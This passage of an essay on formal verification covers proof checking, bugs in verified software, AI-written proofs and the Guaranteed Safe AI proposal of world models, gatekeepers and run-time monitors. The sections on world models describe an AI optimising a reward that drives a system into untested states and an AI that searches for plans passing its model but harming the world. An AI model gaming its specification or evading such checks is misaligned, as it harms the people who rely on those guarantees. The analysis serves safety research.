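Nine years before Fetzer, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, criticised verification on different grounds. It argued that mathematicians become confident of a theorem by explaining its proof to each other, publishing it, simplifying it, and using the result in other work, rather than from the written proof itself. Mistakes tend to be found in the process. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that a proof of a program's correctness should not inspire the same confidence, because it is too long and dull for people to examine in this way. They added that the specification of a real program can be as complicated as the program itself, and that programs change so often that a proof soon describes an old version.

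Fetzer disagreed with them about where the difficulty lay. He argued that people could in principle study program proofs as carefully as they study theorems, but that the gap between the algorithm and the machine would remain.

Proof assistants have since answered the complaint about reading better, because the kernel checks every step, however dull. The largest test of this answer came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any group of people to read in the way De Millo and colleagues described. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified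 the proof within about a day, after running it through several independent checkers.

Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who had not yet understood the proof. He said the computer was "way pickier than I am", so there was a very good chance that the proof would satisfy him too once he had worked through it. He inferred this inductively from the checker's past reliability, much like the reliance on computers that Tymoczko described.

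The social process had moved to the statement of the theorem and the software that checked it. The two communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis is manageable because it is short and mathematicians have worked with it for more than 160 years. A specification for new software may run to thousands of lines that only the people who wrote them have read. De Millo and colleagues' point about specifications is therefore stronger today than their point about proofs.

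### Bugs in verified software

Everything outside the proof that must be right for the theorem to apply to a running program is called its trusted base. An error can be in any of four places:

- The specification may describe something other than what people wanted.
- Verified code may depend on unverified code, such as an operating system, that does not do what the proof assumes.
- The checker may accept a proof with an invalid step.
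- The hardware may not follow the semantics.

Compilers provide a good test because there are verified and unverified ones that do the same job. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in the compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy began in the 2000s, has a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the original program's semantics allows. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler.

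For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on some valid programs.

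Csmith found bugs in CompCert, but none in the middle part of the compiler, which CompCert's proof covered and where every other compiler tested had bugs. Some were in the front end, which reads the source program and which nobody had verified at the time. Another problem came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number in an instruction fit into 16 bits. The developers had expected the next program in the chain to reject larger numbers, and it did. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the version under development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

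*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes 16 bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must agree even when messages are late or a machine fails. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found the bugs by reading code and running tests. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None of the 16 was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

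One of Verdi's bugs was in unverified code, where the developers had assumed that each read from the network would deliver a client's whole request. The internet protocol they used can deliver a request in pieces, and when it did, the server crashed. Their assumption about the network was false, like the tank operator's assumption about the inflow.

Both studies suggest that proofs are reliable for the parts of a system they cover. This evidence is itself inductive. The studies examined a few systems for a limited time, and more testing might have found an error in a verified part.

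A 2026 test had a similar result. AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and had proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The theorem covered any data smaller than a gigabyte, though a later version lets the user choose the limit. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then told a Claude agent to attack it. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times.

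They found no memory errors in the verified code. The runs were not independent samples of ordinary use. If they had been, the rule of three would put the chance of such an error at no more than about one in 35 million per run, but that bound would not apply to inputs from an attacker, who does not choose them at random. Even a 100-byte file can take 2⁸⁰⁰ different forms, which is too many to test, but the proof covers all of them.

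The agent did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP archives, and no theorems covered that part. If a header gave a file's size as several exabytes, the program would crash trying to reserve the memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, like the total in the tank's program. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and may write far more than 23 bytes into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the error.

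Neither bug contradicted the theorem about compression. That theorem was also weaker than it sounds, since a program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it too. The developers' other proofs and tests show that lean-zip produces files in the right format.

Translation between languages can introduce the same kind of gap. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, checked cryptographic code written in Rust by translating it into Lean and proving theorems about the translation. According to the paper, other researchers had found that Hax, one of the translation tools, does not preserve the meaning of some Rust programs. Klaus and colleagues therefore kept to a simpler type of program for which they considered Hax reliable.

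A further example is FlashProve, a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. Its developers at Anthropic and elsewhere built two programs to check this evidence. One has a Lean proof that it accepts only what the system's main theorem covers, but it is slow, so users will normally run the other, a faster program written in C++. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the two programs agreed on every test. Trust in the fast program therefore rests on induction from those tests. The team also does not guarantee that its paper, Lean definitions and running code describe the same system, and someone has to compare them by hand.

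Errors in checkers are rarer but can be worse, because they can affect any theorem. Lean's kernel normally checks every step of a calculation, but Lean also allows a proof to rely on the result of compiled code, which is faster. The security company Trail of Bits found a case in which ordinary evaluation "proved" that a piece of text was empty and compiled code "proved" that it was not. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) could use this one to derive the theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the contradiction in about three hours and the remaining mismatch in five days.

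Independent checkers reduce this risk. Several programmers have written their own kernels for Lean in different languages, and a false proof would have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers that examined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those formal proofs also need a checker, so a user still has to trust some program.

Engineers can prove that a processor's design matches its specification. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes a proof that, for any stream of instructions, one processor design performs the same memory operations as the formal specification. The company still recommends combining such proofs with ordinary tests. The proof covers only the design, so it can't rule out faults introduced when a factory makes the chip.

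A chip can break the semantics even when the program contains no mistake. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim and colleagues repeatedly read the same rows of a memory chip, and electrical interference changed bits in neighbouring rows. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The proof about the ten readings relied at every step on the rule that an instruction leaves the rest of memory unchanged, and that rule was false of those modules. Processors can also be defective from the start or become so with age. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines sometimes calculated wrongly without warning. Unlike a program's text, a machine wears out, and people can learn how fast only from its record and the records of similar machines.

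### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few developers had to worry about these matters because proofs took too much work. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. As of 2009, its 8,700 lines of C had needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a day per line of code (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make proofs much cheaper, and that the hard part would then be writing the right specification. An AI model's tendency to make things up matters less here than elsewhere, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the model can try again.

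At first the models needed close supervision. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project. In early 2026, Klaus and colleagues' AI provers completed two theorems about the limits of a function's output, but people still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants.

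In a larger project, researchers at Theorem, a formal verification company, had AI models translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq to Lean and prove that each translation meant the same as the original. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that the models did 1,237 of them, or 97%, without help. Six very hard statements blocked another 33. People solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the job would have taken people 2.75 years by hand, and it estimates a 350-fold speed-up, but no human team did the job for comparison, and textbook exercises are simpler than most commercial software.

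The researchers wrote one program that generates all 1,276 specifications, one for each translation, from the original text, so people had to review the definition of "means the same" only once. That definition requires a reversible mapping between the two versions and also requires the parts of each statement to correspond. A reversible mapping alone, the obvious definition, treats all true statements as equivalent, so "true" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct" if the compiler was correct. Under that definition, the kernel would have accepted valid proofs of worthless translations.

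In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem applied AI-written proofs to software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly. They total 180 million lines, an average of almost 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

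The specifications came from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs each library on many inputs and looks for crashes. Claude turned these tests into general claims that the library would finish normally on every allowed input, and Rocq checked the proofs. Some claims could not be proved because they were false, and this exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer would be very unlikely to try such an input. Claude also repaired faulty code and proved the new version correct, which partly answers De Millo and colleagues' point that programs change faster than their proofs.

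The assumptions were explicit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The programs must also run as a single thread, doing one thing at a time. The theorems do not apply to the many real programs that run several threads on other processors. The specification rules out crashes but not wrong output, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square would still meet it.

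A later experiment at Anthropic shows how much it helps to know which property to check. Researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, each of which made the software break one of its own rules. In one set of trials, they also told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that by writing informal correctness proofs, the model found all 21 bugs when it had the rule, but only eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of a specification, because the researchers supplied the rule they knew the program had broken, while a developer who writes a specification in advance doesn't know which rule the program will break.

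AI models can write specifications too. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude Code could turn ordinary English descriptions into "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. They are only arguably valid because no kernel can compare a formal statement with what a person meant by an English one. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies a program, chooses what to prove and proves it, with almost no human work. It produced more than 1,200 theorems about three real programs and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. Anyone who relies on those theorems still has to read them to find out what they guarantee. *Cyber Defence* (Metz) adds that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program, and a property that nobody thought of will not be in the specification.

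An AI model could now probably prove in minutes that the tank controller's program never crashes and that it opens the drain whenever the average reading is 80 or more, which represents a water level of at least 8 units. Both theorems would hold whatever the inflow, because they concern only the program. But the operator wants to know that the tank will not overflow, and to prove that, someone has to write a specification that covers the water as well as the program.

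## Formal verification of a world model

A specification that covers the water requires a mathematical description of how water enters and leaves the tank. A proof can then cover both the program and this description. Engineers already verify some aircraft controllers against models of their surroundings. In 2024, a group of AI researchers proposed doing the same for advanced AI systems, which may affect much more of the world than a tank controller does.

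People who speak of verifying a world model may have any of three claims in mind:

- The system meets its specification in every case that the model allows.
- A simple model covers everything that a more detailed model allows.
- The most detailed model is true of the world.

The two-case proof showed that the tank's level stays within its limits in every case the model allows. A proof can also show that a simple model allows every behavior a detailed one allows, since both are mathematical objects. But no proof can show that the most detailed model is true of the world, because applying a proof to a real pump always requires also assuming that the model describes the pump well enough.

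### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot show that an advanced AI system is safe, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components:

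- A world model describes what may happen after each action that the AI takes. For every state of the world and every action, it gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and over what the AI will observe.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

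The world model gives a set of distributions because people sometimes don't know the probabilities. The tank's model is an extreme case, since it allows any inflow between 0 and 2 and assigns no probabilities. If it also gave the drain a 1 in 10,000 chance of sticking each minute, the verifier would have to find the inflow pattern that made an overflow most likely and use the probability of an overflow under that pattern as its upper bound.

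Such a guarantee doesn't require understanding how the AI works. Suppose that at each reading an AI proposes a drain rate between 0 and 4 units for the next minute, and a small program, the gatekeeper, checks it. At level L, the gatekeeper accepts a rate *d* only if L + 2 − *d* is at most 10 and L − *d* is at least 0. The first condition prevents an overflow even at the model's maximum inflow, and the second ensures that there is enough water to drain even if nothing flows in. At a level of 9, for example, the gatekeeper accepts any rate from 1 to 4. If the AI proposes anything else, the gatekeeper applies the original rule, which opens the drain fully at 8 or more and otherwise keeps it shut. By mathematical induction, the level in the model stays between 0 and 10 whatever the AI proposes.

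Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if researchers succeeded in building them:

- **Level 0:** There is no explicit world model. The developers' assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and the design of the system.
- **Level 1:** The world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- **Level 2:** A machine-learning system generates causal models with probabilities. People test it by checking that it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written.
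- **Level 3:** Human experts have fully audited the causal models, which a machine may have helped to write.
- **Level 4:** Someone has formally verified that the models are sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** There is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

One system can combine several levels. The theorem that the controller's program opens the drain whenever the average reading is 80 or more belongs to level 5, because it holds whatever the inflow. No level 5 theorem can rule out an overflow, because in some possible worlds 100 units arrive in a minute. Level 5, the top of the scale, therefore offers the most certainty, but only about a narrow range of properties.

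Dalrymple and colleagues write that models built by hand would reach level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with their definitions. An engineer wrote the tank's model by hand from what she knew about pumps, but it has not reached level 4 unless someone has derived it from physics.

### Sound abstraction

Level 4 depends on the idea of a sound abstraction, which relates a detailed model to a simple one through a rule that matches each detailed state with one or more simple states that represent it. Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness for models whose steps have probabilities. Without probabilities, the abstraction is sound if, whenever the detailed model can go from one state to another, the simple model can go from every state that represents the first to some state that represents the second. Everything that can happen in the detailed model then has a counterpart in the simple one.

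In the tank example, the detailed model is the original one, in which the level can be any number from 0 to 10. The simple model has only three states: "low" (below 8), "high" (from 8 to 10) and "overflow" (above 10). Water at a low level rises by at most 2, so it ends below 10, which is either low or high. Water at a high level ends between 4 and 8, which is also either low or high, since exactly 8 counts as high. The simple model therefore needs four steps: low to low, low to high, high to low and high to high. None of these leads to overflow, so the simple model never reaches it. Because the abstraction is sound, the detailed model never overflows either.

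Here, proving that the abstraction is sound takes as much work as the original proof. Abstraction is more useful when a system has too many states to search but a sound abstraction of it has few enough for a computer to check them all.

A sound abstraction is usually an over-approximation, meaning that it allows more behaviours than the detailed model does. The three-state model allows the level to stay high forever. In the detailed model, the drain is never open for more than two minutes in a row, because a level of at most 10 falls to at most 8 after one minute and at most 6 after two. The three-state model contains no error but is too coarse to prove this, so an operator who wants a proof has to use the detailed model.

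A sound abstraction is easy to find if it doesn't have to be useful. A model in which the level can change by anything from −4 to +2 each minute, whether the drain is open or shut, is also a sound abstraction of the original. But it allows a rise from 9 to 11, so it cannot rule out an overflow. The hard part is finding an abstraction that is simple enough to analyse and still rules out the harm.

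### From the pump to the laws of physics

Sound abstractions can be stacked. If the tank model covers everything that the pump model allows, and the pump model covers everything that the laws of physics allow, then the tank model covers everything that physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to how scientists treat fluids as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and atoms as made of elementary particles.

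A small part of such a stack might derive the limit on the inflow from the conservation of energy. Suppose one unit of water is 100 litres, or 100 kilograms, and the pump lifts it 3 metres from a pond. Lifting each unit takes at least 100 × 9.81 × 3 = 2,943 joules. If the motor can deliver at most 98 watts to the water, it supplies at most 98 × 60 = 5,880 joules a minute, enough for about 1.998 units. Friction can only reduce the inflow. Given the law, the height and the motor's limit, it is a theorem that the inflow never exceeds 2 units a minute.

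Suppose heavy rain raises the pond by a metre. The pump has to lift the water only 2 metres, so each unit takes 1,962 joules and the same motor can deliver 2.997 units a minute. If the level reads 7.9, the tank overflows. No law of physics has changed, and the derivation is still correct for a lift of 3 metres.

A level 4 model therefore depends on two things that nobody can prove. One is that the laws are right. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics is unfinished, but argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in some domains. Quantum gravity, for example, does not appear to affect today's AI systems. They suggest that the specification should also require the system to stay within those domains. Scientists know which domains these are from past experiments, so Hume's argument applies to the laws of physics as it does to the pump's record. But scientists have tested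 the conservation of energy in so many other systems that the evidence for it is far stronger than the record of any one pump, so an engineer who derives the limit from physics relies on a much stronger inductive premise.

The other premise is that the measurements are right and stay right. The laws of physics do not determine how high the pond is. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about medicine in a footnote. Even a perfect model of physical change would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on what human cells are like, which people have to infer from data. The proof about the pump relies on both the conservation of energy and the height of the pond. The height is much less certain, and this limits how far the conclusion can be trusted.

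### The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ

If a world model may be wrong, the guarantee should allow for it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose that someone has proved that a system meets its specification for *n* steps relative to the model, and that the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Then the system will meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least:

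(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model has been right at every earlier step, it is right at the next one with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The probability that it is right for all *n* steps is therefore at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. While the model is right, the theorem applies and the specification holds, so the specification holds for all *n* steps with at least this probability. The true probability may be higher, because some errors in the model don't violate the specification.

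The tank's model takes one step a minute. If ε is one in a million, the bound is about 0.999 for 1,000 steps (17 hours), 0.59 for a year and 0.37 for a million steps (almost two years). For any ε above 0, the bound approaches 0 as the period gets longer.

The multiplication also assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. If a part is certain to fail once in the next million minutes, and every minute is equally likely, the chance of a failure in any particular minute is one in a million, but the chance of a million minutes without a failure is 0, not 0.37. This is because the chance of a failure in the next minute rises with each minute that passes without one. Adams's bound on the uncertainty of a conclusion does not need this assumption. It gives 1 − *n*ε, which is 0.999 for 1,000 steps and 0 for a million.

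One response is to guarantee only a short period and verify the system again before it continues. This makes the proof easier, and each period of 1,000 minutes has a guarantee of 0.999. But if the engineer only repeats the same proof, the combined guarantee for a thousand periods is still about 0.37. To improve on this, she has to learn something between periods, for instance by measuring the height of the pond.

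### Where ε comes from

The value of ε in the bound cannot come from mathematics alone. To guarantee with probability 0.99 that the tank will not overflow for a year, the engineer needs an ε of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per minute. By the rule of three, supporting a figure that low requires a record of about 157 million clean minutes, which is one tank watched for 300 years or 300 similar tanks watched for one year.

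Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation, writing that if a self-driving car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. That estimate is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete the test without a failure about 37% of the time. They also warn that conditions may change, since other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

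Engineers can establish a low failure rate faster by combining safeguards. If two independent safeguards each fail in at most one minute in 10,000, both fail together in at most one minute in 100 million. Testing each safeguard to support its own rate takes only 30,000 minutes without a failure, or about three weeks. However, the combined rate depends on independence, as it did for the three sensors. To confirm it from the record alone, the engineer would need 300 million minutes without a joint failure, or about 570 years.

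This weakens the contrast between guarantees and tests. Dalrymple and colleagues reject tests as a sufficient basis for safety partly because a system may face conditions the tests didn't cover. An ε derived from tests has the same weakness. Still, testing a world model has advantages over testing an AI system directly. The same pump model can be used for many controllers, and its premises are specific enough to check separately with a wattmeter or a measuring stick.

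### When the AI changes the conditions

A figure for ε also depends on how the system was operating when the data was collected. Suppose the sensor's electronics sit at the 8-unit mark, and their seal keeps water out for several minutes but not for an hour. Under the original rule, the water never stays above 8 for more than two minutes, because the drain opens at the next reading and lowers it. After three million clean minutes, the engineer concludes that ε is no more than one in a million.

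She then lets an AI choose the drain rate, subject to the gatekeeper, and rewards it for storing as much water as possible. The AI learns to propose the smallest rate that the gatekeeper will accept. Once the level reaches 8, this rate is L − 8. The level at the next reading is therefore L + *u* − (L − 8) = 8 + *u*, where *u* is the inflow, and the water never drops below 8 again. Within an hour or so the sensor leaks and starts giving false readings. The gatekeeper's calculations are still correct, but they now use the wrong level.

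The AI moved the tank into a condition missing from the record because the model treated that condition as safe and the reward favoured it. The AI had no information about the fault and was not looking for it. The bound would have held if ε had been a limit for every state the AI could bring about, but the engineer's record supported only an average over the states the old controller had produced.

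An AI that searched for errors in the model would be more dangerous. If it did better by breaking the specification, it could try many plans and choose one that passes in the model but does harm in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for "harm" may match people's judgements well in ordinary situations but can diverge from them when a capable system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if an AI is good at planning. The same reasoning applies to world models. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect powerful AI to create new situations, and advise assuming that conditions will change.

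The engineer could add a rule that keeps the system within conditions the record covers. For example, the gatekeeper could require the level to fall below 8 at least once every two minutes. But to write this rule she has to know that the time spent under water matters, and her model did not include it. A new policy always differs from the old one, and logic does not determine which differences matter, just as it does not determine whether to expect green or grue emeralds.

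### Can anyone build a good enough model?

Critics of the proposal doubt that people can build adequate world models for the dangers that matter most. They point out, as Fetzer did about programs, that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars and use formal methods for parts of them, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Defenders agree that their guarantees hold only relative to a model, but they disagree with the critics about how good that model can be.

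DNA synthesis is a good test of this disagreement. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that verifies that the risk of harm from a given DNA sequence is below a conservative limit. The critics reply that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating trillions of cells over years, and that nobody can take the measurements of a human body needed to start such a simulation. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life.

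The defenders answer that a sound over-approximation doesn't need to predict the course of an illness. It might be enough to show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, since the virus then couldn't infect anyone. This test would also reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies.

This is a good reply to the demand for a complete simulation, but it does not yet provide the guarantee, because a sequence can do harm in other ways. It might produce a toxin or infect crops, or someone might insert it into cells with gene-editing tools. A sound model has to allow for each of these, and every addition makes it reject more sequences. A model that rejects all sequences would be sound but useless, like the one in which the tank's level may always rise by 2. Nobody has shown that a sound model for this task could still let biologists do most of their work.

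A much narrower guarantee may be feasible. Engineers could try to prove that a synthesis machine will make only the sequences on a list approved by a panel of experts. The proof would not require a model of the human body, but people would have to trust the experts' list.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may also be unable to be both accurate and understandable. They suggest allowing each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This works when the system can avoid harm whatever people do, as when a car can stop in time for any pedestrian who moves no faster than a sprinter, but not for a chatbot, because people can use an innocuous answer for almost anything. At least one prominent defender of the approach concedes that it is unsuitable for chatbots and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and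 other systems that scientists understand well.

Some objections to formal verification rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide every question about what programs do. Defenders reply that engineers do not need to verify every possible program, because they can design systems that are easy to verify.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more ambitious argument that good enough models are possible. In many of the worst scenarios, an AI very reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough. So if AI systems can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models can exist. The argument has two gaps. People might be unable to read or audit the AI's model. And a model good enough to find one route to success may not be good enough for a proof of safety, which has to cover everything that might happen.

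Their most general reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone who trusts an AI because it passed its tests assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests, usually without listing them. An engineer who relies on the pump's model has written down "3 metres" and "98 watts", so a colleague can ask what would happen if the pond rose. This is a real advantage, and regulators in other industries already require similar lists of assumptions.

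However, this does not mean that all methods assume equally much. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. That may be true if ensuring it requires near-certainty, but people can have good evidence without being nearly certain. For example, patients have good evidence for a medicine that has passed large trials, even if nobody can model exactly how it works.

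The reply that a model can include uncertainty about itself has a similar limit, because the engineer can include only the uncertainties she has thought of. If she is unsure of the pond's height, she can allow for any lift from 2 to 3 metres, and the verifier will show that the tank may overflow. She had not thought of the leaking seal, so the only allowance for it was whatever she had included in ε for errors in general.

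### Run-time monitoring

A system can also check its model while it runs, as Mitsch and Platzer proposed. At each step, a monitor compares the sensor readings with the behavior the model allows. If they don't match, the monitor switches to a simpler backup controller, which brings the system to a safe state.

Even a system with a real guarantee can need a monitor, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. A monitor can detect some of the cases in which the model is wrong.

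The monitor has to act before the harm occurs. Suppose the level reads 7.9 and the inflow jumps to 3. The tank fills in 2.1/3 = 0.7 minutes, or 42 seconds. A monitor that compares the level from one minute to the next would detect the excessive rise 18 seconds too late. A flow meter on the inlet could detect it almost at once and close a valve.

Even then, the design needs some spare capacity. With the original settings, the level may already be just below 10 when a surge begins, which leaves no time to respond. Suppose the engineer sets the drain to open at 7 instead of 8, starts with at most 9 units of water, and installs a valve that shuts off the inlet within 15 seconds of the inflow exceeding 2. In the worst case, the reading is just below 7, so the drain stays shut. Water flows in at 2 units a minute for 45 seconds, which adds 1.5 units and brings the level to nearly 8.5. The inflow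 then surges to 6 units a minute, which adds another 1.5 units in the 15 seconds before the valve closes, and the level stops just below 10.

The monitored tank can therefore survive any surge of up to 6 units a minute. The engineer now has to assume that the inflow will never exceed 6, rather than 2, and also that the flow meter works and the valve closes in time. These assumptions are safer, because a pond would have to rise by 2 metres before the same motor could deliver 6 units a minute. They are still assumptions about the world, supported by measurements and past performance.

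Stopping is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody should switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so the controller needs a backup that can bring the car to a halt. If the tank supplied cooling water to a furnace, closing the inlet might be worse than letting the tank overflow.

Monitors also work only where they can detect a departure from the model in time to correct it. The flow meter would not detect a leaking sensor, though a second sensor might. Finding a mistake in the biological model is too late if a synthesis machine has already produced a dangerous virus and someone has carried it away. For such actions, people have to rely on the model being right the first time.

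### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple launched the programme, and its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Another aim was to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

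In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to spend £18 million on an organisation that would develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that AI would soon gain many of the abilities the programme needed without its help, and that the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The programme redirected the money to a wider set of tools for formal modelling and verification, which any AI could use.

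The programme later moved its practical work from physical systems to cybersecurity. It cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the plan's hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. If anyone can use such AI directly, offering a safer way to use it protects the public less, and defending computer systems against attack becomes more urgent.

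In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director and was one of his co-authors on the 2024 proposal.

These reasons do not include a failed attempt to build adequate world models. The programme said in 2025 that its confidence in the original vision was unchanged, and under the revised thesis it still aims to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. In the near future, however, the change means it will produce less evidence about guarantees for physical systems, which critics doubt most. Software is an easier case because people define most of the environment a program runs in.

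A more recent version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. A separate team of attackers will test each system and can look for the kinds of fault researchers have found in other verified software.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the work of finding proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and she wants tools that help people examine these. She also acknowledges a problem critics had raised about the 2024 proposal. Someone who receives a proof from another organisation needs a good reason to think it concerns the system in front of them. For the tank, an AI could recalculate the greatest possible inflow for any height of the pond in less than a second, but someone would still have to measure the pond.

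## Experiments with proofs inside learned models

An engineer wrote the tank's model from what she already knew about pumps and drains, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to work out the rules by experiment before it can prove anything from them. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that does both. It plays a video game without knowing the rules, writes down rules that fit what it has seen, and then proves theorems about those rules in Lean. The researchers had the program that runs the game, so they could check which theorems were also true of the game itself.

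### Learning rules from play

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games in which players must discover both the rules and the goal. The method, the Algebraic World Model (AWM), has three stages.

In the first stage, the agent plays and writes hypotheses as short Python programs, each about one mechanism, such as what a button does. After each batch of moves, it checks every hypothesis against the whole record. If a hypothesis conflicts with a recorded move, the software blocks further play until the agent revises or withdraws it. Across 25 games, the agent wrote 742 hypotheses and withdrew 143.

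Next, the agent merges hypotheses that describe the same thing. In one game, buttons move coloured tiles, and the player wins by getting the right colours into marked slots. The agent replaced eleven hypotheses about four kinds of button with one rule, that every button rearranges the tiles without changing their colours.

Finally, the agent translates its rules into Lean and proves theorems about them. In the tile game, the merged rule implies that the number of tiles of each colour never changes. When the researchers recoloured the only yellow tile on a level that required one, the agent proved that no sequence of clicks could win. Like the proof about the tank, this proof uses an invariant.

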